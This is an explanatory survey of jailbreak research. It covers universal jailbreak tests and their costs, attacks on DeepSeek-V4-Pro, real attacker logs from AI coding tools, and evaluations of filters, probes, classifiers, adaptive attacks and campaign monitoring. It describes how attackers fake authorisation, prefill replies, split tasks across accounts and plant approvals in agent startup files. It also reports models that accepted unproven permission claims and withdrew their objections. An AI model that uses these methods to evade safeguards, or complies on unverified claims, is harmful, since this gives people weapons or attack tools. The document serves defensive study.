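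The researchers collected 67 jailbreak techniques, many of them adapted from papers, code repositories and online forums. They combined these into fixed prompts, excluding any attack that changes in response to the target. They drew 1,000 of the more than 100 million possible combinations at random and had an experienced red-teamer (someone who attacks systems to test them) put together another 500.

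The 360 test requests covered five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. The researchers first tested each combination on eight requests per domain. If it succeeded on at least half in a domain, they tested it on 24 more, and if it again succeeded on at least half, they used the domain's full set of 72. They called a combination a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least 75% of the full set in any one domain.

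| Target model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert combinations | Average spending per jailbreak found by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

The expert's choices were 12 times as likely as random ones to work on Grok 4.5 and 26 times as likely on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The expert relied on a small set of techniques with a good record and left out many that had no effect or made the attack worse. Most of the skill was in knowing which techniques not to combine, as in Bugnot and colleagues' experiment with pairs.

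The two older models, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, had no universal jailbreaks either. In the Italian study, tree search and persuasion succeeded against Opus 4.8 on an average of 21.9% of requests for help with developing software exploits. Opus 4.8 could resist every reusable attack in the FAR.AI test and still be vulnerable to tree search, because tree search looks for a new prompt for each request, while a universal jailbreak must work on three-quarters of requests with the same design.

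### How reliable the cost figures are

The $58 figure is total spending divided by the number of jailbreaks found. Timm and colleagues also estimated what an attacker would spend to find the first one, using

$$\text{cost}=\bar c\,\bigl[K_1+\bar s\,(K_2-K_1)\bigr]\times\frac{|V|}{\sum_v w_v}\times R$$

Here *c̄* is the average price of a query. The attacker screens each combination on *K*₁ = 8 requests, then tests the share *s̄* that pass on more requests, for a total of *K*₂ = 103. |*V*| is the number of combinations, and *w_v* is the chance that combination *v* passes both stages. *R* raises the cost when the successful combinations are near-copies of each other.

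By the second estimate, the first jailbreak costs between $102 and $206 on Grok 4.5, depending on the domain, and between $307 and $581 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. These ranges exclude biology, where random search found no jailbreaks on any model. The domains rank differently by average spending. Cyber is Grok's cheapest domain on that measure, at $24, but the most expensive of the four by the second estimate, at $206.

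The researchers give a lower bound of about $14,200 for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and they use it to claim that costs differ by more than a hundredfold between models. They report the same bound whether or not the attacker screens combinations first, which is hard to reconcile with the formula. When nearly every combination fails, screening should cut the number of queries per combination from 103 to about eight, so the bound for an attacker who screens could be about 13 times lower. The ranking of the models would not change, but the gap between them might be much smaller than reported.

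Finding no jailbreaks in 1,000 random draws also doesn't rule out that many exist. It suggests that at most about 0.3% of the hundred million possible combinations work, which could still be about 300,000.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, overstates one result by saying that $58 is enough to develop an attack on Grok 4.5 that worked in every domain tested. In the technical report, $58 is the average cost of a jailbreak that works in at least one domain, and none of the jailbreaks found by random search worked reliably in biology.

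The automatic judge may have contributed to the lack of successes in biology. Compared with human labels on 600 answers, it missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks overall and 33.3% of those in biology. At that rate, a jailbreak that worked on every biology request would score only about 67% on average, too low to count as universal. The judge can't be the whole explanation, since ten expert-built combinations passed the test in biology on Grok 4.3. The services also blocked most plain biology requests before the model produced any text.

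The Claude and GPT models had no universal jailbreaks in any domain. Missed jailbreaks are a less likely explanation for this result, because human reviewers found no real jailbreaks in 200 randomly chosen answers from two earlier models, Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5.

As a baseline, Timm and colleagues sent all 360 requests ten times each without a jailbreak. Grok 4.5 gave at least one harmful answer to 15 of them, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol to one each, and Fable 5 to none. Repetition alone achieved little, unlike on older and smaller models. Anthropic's service rejected all of the Fable 5 queries before the model answered. Fable 5's strong result therefore reflects blocking by the service as well as the model's own training, and similar blocking may explain many of its empty replies in the Italian study.

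### A model that refused every plain request

Good results on plain requests can be deeply misleading. Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026), in *Security Stress Test*, attacked DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, through its developer's own service in May 2026. It refused every direct request about weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and terrorism. They then tried three fixed attacks:

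| Attack | Success rate | Attacker's time |
|---|---|---|
| Public jailbreak written for an earlier DeepSeek model | 100% | 15 minutes |
| Invented special authorisation | 99.6% | 45 minutes |
| Text inserted at the start of the model's reply | 99.6% | 150 minutes |

None of these attacks needed an automated search, and the most successful needed no new writing. The developer can add filters to its own service but can't fix copies that people have already downloaded.

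The cloud company Ubicloud gave the same model 93.5 out of 100 for resisting jailbreaks, based on JailbreakBench's PAIR and GCG attacks. Different requests and scoring may explain part of the contrast, but a high score against two well-known research attacks evidently doesn't rule out near-total failure against a prompt from social media.

Skilled people are still a harder test than any fixed set of prompts. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that the UK AI Security Institute has jailbroken every frontier system it has tested. Safeguards did improve, as the time needed to jailbreak some models rose from ten minutes to seven hours within six months.

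### Newer models

Developers have since released successors to many of these models. F5, which sells security products, already includes Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Grok 4.7 in its *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*.

In August, F5 (2026) placed Fable 5 at the top of its board and Grok 4.5 at the bottom, which agrees with FAR.AI's results. On the later list, Grok 4.7 at its high setting ranks third and Fable 5.1 seventh, but only about one point out of 100 separates them, so their order means little. Grok's rise from the bottom suggests that a developer can quickly improve resistance to common attacks, though an index of common attacks doesn't measure whether the new version would withstand an expert or a tree search. The Italian results for Fable 5.1 suggest that a newer version isn't necessarily safer.

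### What real attackers did

In the tests above, researchers posed as criminals. In August 2026, Cisco Talos, Cisco's threat-intelligence group, studied real attackers using prompt logs and other files they had left on computers running AI coding tools such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. The attackers had accidentally exposed these files online and mostly used closed models, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026).

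Talos found that attackers usually just claimed to have permission, and the model complied. It found no elaborate encoding or other sophisticated tricks. Many attackers said they owned the equipment they were targeting. Others described the work as a security competition or a bug bounty search. Some split a risky job across several sessions and files, or wrote blanket approvals into the files that a coding tool reads at the start of each session.

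One attacker asked for software to flood websites with traffic, and said it was for testing defences on a home network. The model asked some questions and then built it. It began to object only after the attacker turned out to control nearly 2,000 Android televisions, and by then the basic tool worked. The objections still had some effect, because the attacker had little programming skill and needed the model's help to fix every fault.

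Another attacker was building a system to send bulk email. The model objected that the recipients had never signed up and compared the plan to phishing. The attacker replied that the addresses belonged to the company's former users. Although the file names contradicted this story, the model accepted it without evidence, withdrew its objection and supplied its own explanation for the names. This was refinement in the ordinary sense, since the attacker changed the argument after a refusal, but it took one new claim rather than a tree of prompts.

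Benchmarks miss much of this behaviour. AdvBench and HarmBench mostly test whether a model will answer a single, openly harmful request, whereas many of the requests in the logs would have been legitimate if the attacker's claim had been true. A model could refuse every request in either benchmark and still help to build an attack tool one harmless-looking part at a time. Benchmarks also usually treat a model's refusal as the final outcome, but one attacker in the logs responded to refusals by switching to a model without safety training, which completed the task.

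The logs are an equally incomplete guide to what developers should defend against. Talos could study only attackers who had been careless with their files, and more careful ones may use better methods. The cases it describes involve cybercrime and spam, so they provide little information about rarer, more dangerous requests, such as those about biological weapons. The logs also can't provide a success rate, because nobody knows how many similar attempts failed and left no trace.

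Someone who can get help by claiming to have permission has no reason to run a tree search, so the attackers' use of simple methods doesn't show that automated attacks are harmless. If developers begin to check such claims, more attackers may find a tree search worthwhile.

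## Tests of filters and safety training under repeated and combined attack

Developers defend a model by training it to refuse harmful requests more reliably or by adding filters that check prompts and answers. Most of these defences did well in their developers' own tests, which often used a fixed set of known jailbreaks. An attacker who keeps trying or combines methods is a harder test.

### Perplexity filters and random perturbation

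Developers built the perplexity filter against GCG, whose strings look like gibberish. The filter uses a small language model to measure how surprising a prompt is. For a prompt of *T* tokens, the perplexity is

$$\mathrm{PPL}(x)=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})\right)$$

Ordinary sentences have low perplexity and random tokens have high perplexity. The filter blocks any prompt above a chosen threshold.

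Perplexity filtering works well against GCG and hardly at all against attacks written in normal language. In *JailbreakRadar*, Chu, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that a perplexity filter cut GCG's average success rate from 57% to 9% but left PAIR and TAP unchanged. Tan and colleagues also found no effect on PAIR, TAP, AutoDAN-Turbo or their own Strategy Bandit. They set the threshold at the highest perplexity of any plain AdvBench request. This is lenient, but a stricter filter would also block more harmless prompts.

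Random perturbation exploits a different weakness of GCG strings, which often stop working if a few characters change. The best-known version, SmoothLLM, makes several copies of the prompt, changes random characters in each, and returns an answer that agrees with the majority. Chu and colleagues did not include it in their benchmark, and Ahmed and colleagues left it for future work when they tested combined attacks.

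Simple probability suggests that repeated attempts could still get past SmoothLLM. Suppose a prompt gets a harmful answer on 30% of tries, as the successful Best-of-N prompts did when Hughes and colleagues sent them again. If SmoothLLM made ten copies and each behaved independently, more than half would comply only about 5% of the time, down from 30% without the defence. But an attacker who sent the same prompt 50 times would still succeed at least once about 91% of the time.

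### Eight defences against the same attacks

Chu and colleagues tested the perplexity filter alongside seven other defences:

- Self-Reminder adds an instruction telling the model to answer responsibly. Its developers aimed it at handwritten jailbreaks.
- Erase-and-check deletes parts of the prompt and checks whether what remains is harmful, which helps when an attack has added a string such as GCG's.
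- OpenAI's moderation classifier and three versions of Meta's Llama Guard look for harmful content of any kind.
- Prompt Guard, a small classifier also from Meta, looks for prompts that resemble known jailbreaks.

The benchmark has nine target models and 160 requests in 16 categories, with GPT-4 Turbo as judge. The table gives average success rates for six of the attacks. GCG and AutoDAN ran only on the five open models.

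| Attack | No defence | Perplexity filter | Prompt Guard | Llama Guard 3 | All eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 57% | 9% | 12% | 17% | 2% |
| AutoDAN | 70% | 70% | 0% | 36% | 0% |
| Simple Adaptive Attack | 87% | 87% | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| PAIR | 64% | 64% | 56% | 33% | 16% |
| TAP | 65% | 65% | 59% | 38% | 19% |
| DrAttack | 63% | 63% | 57% | 41% | 36% |

The Simple Adaptive Attack had the highest success rate without a defence, but Prompt Guard reduced it to zero. The attack builds all its prompts around the same handwritten template, which makes them easy to recognise. AutoDAN, which also starts from a handwritten jailbreak, did equally badly. PAIR and TAP write new prompts for each request, and their success rates fell by only a few points.

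Refinement alone doesn't explain which attacks survived. AutoDAN and the Simple Adaptive Attack both search over many steps, while DrAttack, which disguises a request with harmless-looking synonyms, kept more of its success than PAIR or TAP under all eight defences. Chu and colleagues attribute the difference to the more varied prompts produced by attacks that don't start from a known jailbreak.

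The defences also overlapped. If each had stopped attacks independently of the others, all eight together would have cut the success rate to about 5% for PAIR and about 9% for TAP. The measured rates were 16% and 19%. Adding filters therefore has the same problem as adding attacks to a union, because several filters may catch the same prompts and miss the same ones.

It is hard to tell how much harm the remaining success rates represent. Asking the benchmark's questions without a jailbreak already succeeded 42% of the time, mostly in six mild categories such as political activities and impersonation. The rate was 86% for political activities and 3% for illegal activities. Some of PAIR's and TAP's remaining successes may be on requests that the filters were never meant to block. Chu and colleagues also measured only how often attacks bypassed the defences and succeeded, so their results don't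 show how many harmless prompts the eight defences would block together.

### Filters that the attack never meets

Tan and colleagues tested filters on Qwen2.5-7B with 100 AdvBench requests and ten queries per request. They used Llama Guard to filter either the prompts or the answers, and also tried filtering answers with Jev, the scoring model from their own attack.

| Attack | No filter | Llama Guard on prompts | Llama Guard on answers | Jev on answers |
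|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 57% | 32% | 24% | 3% |
| TAP | 76% | 33% | 23% | 4% |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 45% | 10% | 10% | 1% |
| Strategy Bandit | 86% | 47% | 28% | 1% |

Checking the model's answers worked at least as well as checking prompts against every attack. That makes sense because an attacker can disguise a question in many ways but still needs a usable answer.

These figures are probably optimistic, because the researchers applied the filters only to the final prompt or answer, after each search had ended. In a real service, the attack would treat a blocked answer as another refusal and carry on. Llama Guard missed about 30% of TAP's successful answers. If misses were independent, an attack that could produce three successful answers to a request would get at least one past the filter about 66% of the time. That figure would be lower if the filter's errors were correlated, but it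 could be higher if the attack refined its prompts against the filter.

Jev's near-perfect result against the Strategy Bandit follows largely from the test's design. The attack stops when Jev gives an answer a score of at least 0.7, and the filter blocks any answer that scores at least 0.5, so it blocks every answer that ended a search early. The results for PAIR and TAP are better evidence because neither attack used Jev. The test used only harmful requests, so it did not measure the false-alarm rate.

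### Gradient Cuff and JBShield

Some defences examine the target model's internals or behaviour instead of classifying text. *Gradient Cuff* (2024) describes a detector that first estimates how often the target would refuse a prompt, and blocks the prompt if refusal is likely. If the prompt passes, the detector estimates how sharply the tendency to refuse changes when the prompt is altered slightly. A sharp change suggests a jailbreak that only just works. *Gradient Cuff* reports better detection than earlier defences in tests on Llama-2 and Vicuna against six attacks, including GCG, AutoDAN, PAIR and TAP.

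*JBShield* (2025) describes a defence based on two patterns in a model's internal activations, one associated with harmful content and one with jailbreaks. The defence uses them to detect attacks, then strengthens the harmful-content pattern and weakens the jailbreak pattern so that the model is more likely to refuse. Removing either adjustment raised the average attack success rate to 12% or 13%. The paper also tests three attacks adapted to the defence, with 50 prompts per model, and reports that the defence remained effective.

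Ahmed and colleagues then tried both defences against their compositions of GCG with PAIR and GCG with WordGame. On Vicuna 7B, the success rates were:

| Attack | JBShield | Gradient Cuff |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 0.04% | 0% |
| GCG with PAIR | 37% | 58% |
| WordGame | 0% | 0% |
| GCG with WordGame | 0% | 57% |

Both defences blocked every attack on Llama-2 and Llama-3. The paper's abstract overstates the results by describing both compositions as reliably getting past the defences. They got past a defence on only one of the three models, and GCG with WordGame got past only one of the two defences on that model.

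The comparison with PAIR alone is again unfair, because only the combined attack could make repeated queries. The 0.04% is also suspicious, because even one success in the benchmark's 850 requests would be 0.12%. The figure may be a proportion, which would make it 4%. According to a footnote, the Gradient Cuff values come from a different benchmark, but it is unclear which values these are.

Adding GCG to WordGame made almost no difference on undefended models, but it raised the success rate on Vicuna defended by Gradient Cuff from zero to 57%. A combination that adds little in tests without a defence can therefore still help against one. The researchers' explanation would apply equally to WordGame alone, which Gradient Cuff blocked, so the cause remains unclear.

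### Activation probes

Kramár and colleagues trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes read activations that the target model has already computed, so they use far less compute than running a second language model as a monitor. The researchers compared the probes with Gemini models instructed to detect the same requests.

They used two kinds of jailbreak, neither of which appeared in the probes' training data. For one, they applied published jailbreaks, such as fixed strings, to harmful requests. For the other, Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote each request once as part of a story, and a judge model checked that the target's answer was still harmful. The rewriting used no feedback because refinement had worked no better than repeated first attempts in their earlier test.

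| Monitor | Fixed jailbreaks missed | Rewritten requests missed | Ordinary coding prompts wrongly flagged | Very long coding prompts wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected probe | 2.41% | 42.46% | 0.7% | 1.23% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.74% | 20.65% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.64% | 33.87% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Most sensitive probe | 0.8% | 3.94% | 1.88% | 43.97% |

The selected probe looks much better than Gemini 2.5 Flash on fixed jailbreaks but much worse on rewritten requests. A developer who tested only known jailbreaks would have chosen the probe, which misses twice as many new ones as Gemini does. The probe also missed 8.58% of plain harmful requests, a higher share than it missed with published jailbreaks attached, so those jailbreaks may have made the requests easier to spot.

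One probe missed only 3.94% of rewritten requests but flagged 44% of very long harmless prompts. Miss rates therefore mean little without false-alarm rates. The researchers set each probe's threshold by giving false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of missed attacks. In an earlier version, they gave missed attacks a fifth of their final weight, and the selected probe flagged only 0.21% of ordinary coding prompts but missed 69.61% of rewritten requests.

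### Why a filter should not decide at random

Kramár and colleagues got their best results by combining a probe with a language model. The probe allows prompts with low scores, blocks those with high scores and sends the uncertain ones, about 8% of the total, to Gemini 2.5 Flash. This combination had a lower error rate than Flash alone and cost about a fiftieth as much.

Each pair of thresholds gives a particular cost and error rate. To get a cost between those of two settings, a developer could choose between them at random for each prompt. The researchers showed that the setting with the lowest error never needs this random choice. They also argued that it weakens security, because an attacker can repeat a query until the random choice is favourable.

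Suppose the more lenient setting allows a certain jailbreak, the stricter one blocks it, and the system uses the lenient setting 10% of the time. One attempt has a 10% chance of getting past the filter, but 20 attempts have an 88% chance of at least one success. Repeated attempts can also help against SmoothLLM, because its changes are random. A deterministic filter gives the same result for the same prompt, so repeating the prompt doesn't help.

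When a deterministic filter blocks a prompt or answer, the attacker has to find a different one that the filter accepts. Repeated sampling can still work, because Best-of-N changes the prompt on every try and a filter on answers checks new text each time the model responds.

### Constitutional Classifiers

The strongest published results for filters come from Anthropic. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system with one classifier for prompts and another for answers. The answer classifier updates its score after every token and can stop the model partway through an answer. A language model generates the classifiers' training examples from a "constitution", a written list of allowed and forbidden subjects.

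The system is meant to block universal jailbreaks, which the researchers define as methods that reliably extract detailed answers to the great majority of questions in a dangerous subject. A jailbreak that works only occasionally is less useful to a would-be weapon maker, who needs help with many steps and may be unable to tell a correct answer from a wrong one. Blocking universal jailbreaks is a narrower aim than refusing every harmful request, and the tests covered only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

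Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got answers to ten test questions. About 183 people actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail of an unprotected model's answers. Nine reports met that standard on more than six questions. No report contained fully detailed answers to more than five.

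They also pooled each person's reports across jailbreaks, since an attacker could use different ones for different questions. This raised the best result at the stricter standard only from five questions to six.

The prototype refused about 44% of traffic on Anthropic's Claude.ai service, which made it far too strict for normal use. Sharma and colleagues built a more practical version, limited to chemical weapons in the main test. It increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points on a sample of 5,000 conversations and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. They tested this version with automated attacks, so the thousands of hours of human testing apply only to the prototype.

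Another comparison shows how much the classifiers added to safety training. On a sample of the red-teamers' prompts, a model without safety training gave harmful answers to about 16%. Ordinary safety training reduced this to 14%, a prompt classifier to 2%, and both classifiers to 0.5%. The red-teamers had written these prompts to get past the prototype's classifiers, so many of them may have been poor attacks on an unprotected model.

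### The 2026 successor

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports weaknesses in the older design and describes three new versions. The main change was an "exchange classifier", which judges an answer together with the prompt that produced it. Paid testers tried to get answers to eight questions about weapons. An attack counted as a high-risk breach if it got answers to more than five of the questions, with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers.

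| System | Attempts | High-risk breaches | Jailbreaks that answered all eight | Refusals in normal traffic | Computing cost relative to the older design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 0.073% | 100% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Two-stage system | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 0.036% | 27.8% |
| Final system | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

Testers estimated that they spent an average of 27 hours finding each of the four jailbreaks that got answers to all eight questions from the older design. The only high-risk breach of the final system took 30 hours, out of an estimated 1,736 hours of testing.

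The final system is cheap because a probe checks everything and passes only about 5.5% of traffic to a language-model classifier. For those cases, the system combines the two scores:

$$z=0.55\,z_{\text{probe}}+0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

In tests on about 7,000 recorded attacks, combining a probe with a classifier worked better than combining two classifiers. The probe's and classifier's scores were less correlated, so each was more likely to catch what the other missed. The eight overlapping defences in the benchmark lacked this advantage.

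The breach rates are weaker evidence of progress than they appear, though the saving in computation is much clearer. If the final system had been no better than the two-stage one, 198,000 attempts would have produced at most one breach about 48% of the time. If it had been no better than the older design, the chance would have been about 12%. These calculations treat the attempts as independent, which they weren't, but they show that a single breach can establish little.

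Most of the drop in false refusals came before the new architecture. Cunningham and colleagues compare the final system's false-refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% reported in 2025, but their own version of the older design had a rate of only 0.073%.

The bounty programme's testers found no universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system in 569,000 attempts, but experts outside the programme did, using automated tools and substantial effort. The experts' result, which is given in a footnote, is the most relevant to automated attacks. The final system's main results come from the same kind of bounty programme, so they don't show how well it would resist those experts and tools.

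Attacks that get past a classifier can also make the model's answers worse. The researchers tested Claude Opus 4 on difficult science questions, using two attacks of the kind that had worked on the older design. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% with one attack and to 32.3% with the other. Souly and colleagues had found a similar loss of capability with earlier jailbreaks. The difference between the two attacks suggests that attackers may find methods that reduce accuracy less.

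### Training on generated attacks

Developers can also use automated attacks to produce training data. WildTeaming (2024) collects jailbreak tactics from real conversations and combines them into new prompts for safety training. Rapid response (2024) starts with a few examples of a newly discovered jailbreak, generates many variations and trains a filter on them. Both methods depend on the trained model or filter generalising to new attacks, because the next attacker may use a tactic or combination that was not in the training data.

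Constitutional Classifiers provide some of the best evidence that this can work. Sharma and colleagues expanded their training data with translation, paraphrasing, known jailbreaks and combinations of these. They also had a language model invent more attacks, including some that ran over several turns. For testing, they built compositions in the style of Doumbouya and colleagues' h4rm3l and held out 5,681 attempts whose components did not appear in the training transformations. These included new jailbreaks and attacks designed to get past classifiers.

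The model with classifiers blocked more than 95% of the held-out attempts, compared with 14% without them, so the classifiers had learned something more general than a list of jailbreaks. Training with more kinds of transformation, more data or a larger classifier generally improved performance.

The test is still limited because the attempts were fixed in advance, so none could be changed after a block. The researchers also chose the classifiers' thresholds using their jailbreak data, which may have included the held-out set and made the result look slightly better than it should. A 5% chance of success per attempt can also be enough for a patient attacker. However, no single transformation got answers to all ten test questions, so that attacker would have to search again for each step of a longer project.

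Safety training of the model itself has been less effective against repeated attacks. Circuit breakers train a model to disrupt its own processing when it starts to produce harmful content, but Best-of-N and Adversarial Reasoning each succeeded on roughly half of their requests against a model trained this way.

### Attacks designed for the defence

In October 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, a team that included researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, published *The Attacker Moves Second*, which tested 12 published defences against adaptive attacks. Some defences targeted jailbreaks and others prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads for someone else. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defences, although most of the defences' developers had originally reported rates near zero.

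The team searched for attacks using gradients, reinforcement learning, evolutionary search and a competition with more than 500 human participants. These methods are familiar, but the difference was that the researchers chose and tuned an attack for each defence and gave it a large budget. They checked the successful attacks by hand, so errors by an automatic judge are unlikely to explain the results.

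One of the 12, RPO, adds a safety instruction to the model's prompt. Its developers optimised that instruction against generated attacks, but two different adaptive attacks succeeded on 98% and 96% of HarmBench requests. Training against generated attacks evidently does not guarantee that a defence will generalise to others. Constitutional Classifiers were trained on a broader range of examples, which may help, but no one has compared the two approaches under the same attacks.

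Nasr and colleagues conclude that developers should test a defence with attacks designed specifically to break it. Running GCG or TAP with default settings, or replaying old jailbreaks, is a useful minimum because a defence that fails is clearly weak, but passing is much less evidence that a defence is strong. Even a developer's own adaptive test may be too narrow, as JBShield's results on Vicuna suggest.

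They also argue for testing with both people and programs. In their view, human experts still routinely found jailbreaks that automated attacks missed, whereas in earlier research on image classifiers, simple programs were far better than people at finding weaknesses. The two-stage Anthropic system suggests that the strongest test may be experts who use automated tools.

Nasr and colleagues put no tight limit on computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how much computing that would take. They consider a defence insecure if it fails after a day of attack on a cluster of graphics processors. By that standard, the two-stage system also failed. But a defence that makes a jailbreak take days instead of minutes could still stop many attackers, especially if the provider can detect them during the search. Cunningham and colleagues measured that kind of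 protection by recording hours and attempts per breach, while the 90% figures for the other defences do not measure it.

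## Limiting attempts and detecting campaigns

An attack that works 1% of the time is a serious threat only if the attacker can keep trying. A company that hosts a model can limit how many requests each customer sends, close the accounts of customers who keep asking for harmful things, check customers' identities, and look for signs that many requests belong to one attack. These measures can leave an attacker with fewer attempts or make each one more expensive, but they don't make the model refuse more reliably.

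A rate limit, the simplest of these measures, slows an attack without ending it. With a limit of 100 requests a day, PAIR could use its usual 90 queries on the first day. A version with 9,600 queries, as in one test described below, would take 96 days. Rate limits therefore mainly hinder attacks that need many queries. Against efficient attacks, the provider also has to notice failed attempts and act on them.

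### How detection changes the odds

Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and that the provider detects each failed attempt with probability *d*. Detection ends the campaign, meaning the attacker's whole series of attempts. After one attempt, the attacker has either succeeded, lost access, or failed unnoticed and returned to the starting position. The chance *P* of eventual success is therefore

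$$P=p+(1-p)(1-d)P,\qquad\text{so}\qquad P=\frac{p}{p+d-pd}$$

With *p* = 0.01 and *d* = 0.05, the attacker eventually succeeds about 17% of the time, compared with about 60% for an attacker who can make 90 attempts without being detected. The average campaign lasts only 17 attempts. These values are illustrative and don't come from any real service.

| Success per attempt | 90 attempts, no detection | 1% detection | 5% detection | 20% detection |
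|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9% | 9% | 2% | 0.5% |
| 1% | 60% | 50% | 17% | 5% |
| 10% | Nearly 100% | 92% | 69% | 36% |
| 30% | Nearly 100% | 98% | 90% | 68% |

The three detection columns set no limit on attempts, so a campaign that escapes notice can run past 90.

When *p* and *d* are both small, the result depends almost entirely on their ratio. Halving the attack's success rate with a better filter or doubling the chance of detection would each cut the 17% to about 9%.

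Detection is more effective against projects that need many answers. Suppose an attacker needs ten answers and has to find a new prompt for each. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success and each failed attempt has a 5% chance of being detected, the attacker has only about a 2% chance of getting all ten before being detected. With a reusable jailbreak that works 75% of the time, the chance is about 85%. This is a good reason for a provider that monitors its customers to concentrate on blocking universal jailbreaks.

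### Where the illustration breaks down

Closing an account doesn't stop its owner from opening another. If each new account gives the attacker a fresh start, five accounts raise the 17% to 60%, the same as 90 attempts without detection. The protection therefore depends heavily on how difficult and expensive it is to open a new account.

Real monitors may also need several failures to recognise a campaign. If detection can begin only after the fifth failure, the eventual chance of success rises from 17% to 21% for an attack with *p* = 0.01, and from 69% to 82% for one with *p* = 0.10. A success on the first attempt leaves no failure to detect, and tree search found roughly half its successes against the two Fable models in its first step.

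Attackers can also practise on an open model, where the hosted model's provider can't see their attempts. When Sun and colleagues developed suffixes on Llama-3 and sent them to GPT-4, a single attempt worked on 10% of requests. If each attempt has a 5% chance of being detected, an attacker whose success rate per attempt is 10% instead of 1% has a 69% chance of success.

The formula is too pessimistic in one respect. It ignores that a provider may later discover a successful jailbreak, close the account and train its filters to recognise the method. That comes too late to withhold the first answer, but it can stop the attacker from reusing the jailbreak.

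The risk of closing honest customers' accounts limits how aggressive a provider can be. A nurse asking about overdoses or a programmer testing a company's own network may get a refusal, rephrase the question and try again, which looks much like an attacker refining a prompt. If each refusal carried a 5% chance of losing the account, for honest customers and attackers alike, 64% of honest customers who met 20 refusals in a year would lose their accounts. Keeping that figure to 1% would require a chance of about 0.05% per refusal. To keep the chance at 5% for attackers, the monitor would have to be 100 times as likely to act on an attacker's refused request as on an honest customer's.

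### Monitoring a whole session

A monitor can separate the two more easily if it examines more than one request. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) describes a probe that monitors a model's activations during a coding session. Shade, an automated red-teaming agent from the security company Gray Swan, had succeeded on 77 of 88 harmful behaviours without the probe. When the researchers replayed the successful attacks with the probe running, it failed to flag at least one success by the end of the turn for 16 behaviours.

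At one setting, the probe flagged 0.56% of harmless coding sessions. Language models flagged fewer, but they judged each session as a whole, while the probe ran continuously. In the replay, Shade could not change its approach after a flag, so an attacker facing the live monitor might do better.

### Linking requests across accounts

Watching one session doesn't help if the attacker spreads the work over many accounts. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) tests a monitoring system for this case. The system scores each request for suspicion with an ordinary monitor, then groups requests with similar meanings across accounts. When a group contains enough suspicious requests, a language model reviews them together and decides whether they form an attack. About 99% of requests skip this last step, so most customers notice no delay.

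The researchers hid 50 distributed cyberattacks in simulated traffic, with 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one. The linked monitor caught 65.8% of the attacks and interrupted 1.47% of harmless conversations. At the same false-alarm rate, the best ordinary monitor caught 55%, or about five fewer attacks. The linked monitor's advantage shrank as the share of harmless traffic grew. Real attacks are probably much rarer than one conversation in 100, so a large service might gain less. It would also interrupt 14,700 of every million harmless conversations at the same false-alarm rate.

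Speed also matters, because a monitor that catches an attack at its last step has prevented little. At a more sensitive setting, the linked monitor caught 85% of attacks while interrupting 4.3% of harmless conversations, compared with 9% for the ordinary monitor at the same catch rate.

Brown and colleagues designed the monitor to catch attacks split across accounts, but found that it also caught ordinary jailbreaks. Six red-teamers attacked successive versions for two months, using 1,159 user IDs. They tended to reuse variants of the same jailbreak under new IDs, so the monitor flagged harmful requests more often as related activity built up across sessions. Within a single conversation, the flagging rate stopped rising after the first few thousand tokens. Both findings support linking accounts rather than only reading longer conversations. But the red-teamers could work in isolated copies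 of the system, where there may have been little harmless traffic to hide their attacks.

In *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking*, Sabolić, Basani and colleagues (2026) tested a version of the same monitor against refinement attacks. They adapted PAIR so that it learned only whether the defence had blocked each prompt, and allowed it up to 9,600 queries for each of 35 HarmBench requests. PAIR succeeded on 28 requests (80%) against a filter that judged every prompt separately. It succeeded on three (9%) when the defence also grouped similar prompts and blocked any group that a second model judged harmful.

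This is the clearest public measurement of how well linking requests can defend against an iterative jailbreak. New accounts would not have helped PAIR, because the defence ignored who sent each prompt. But the defence blocked 3.5% of harmless prompts from public chat collections, ten times the 0.35% blocked by the filter alone.

The 9% success rate is against the defence only, since no target model had to answer. The researchers also measured it without harmless traffic, which could have made the attack's prompts easier to group. Attackers who adapt to this kind of defence can still get through.

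*Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, suggests that monitoring batches of requests may catch automated attacks that filters on single requests struggle to stop.

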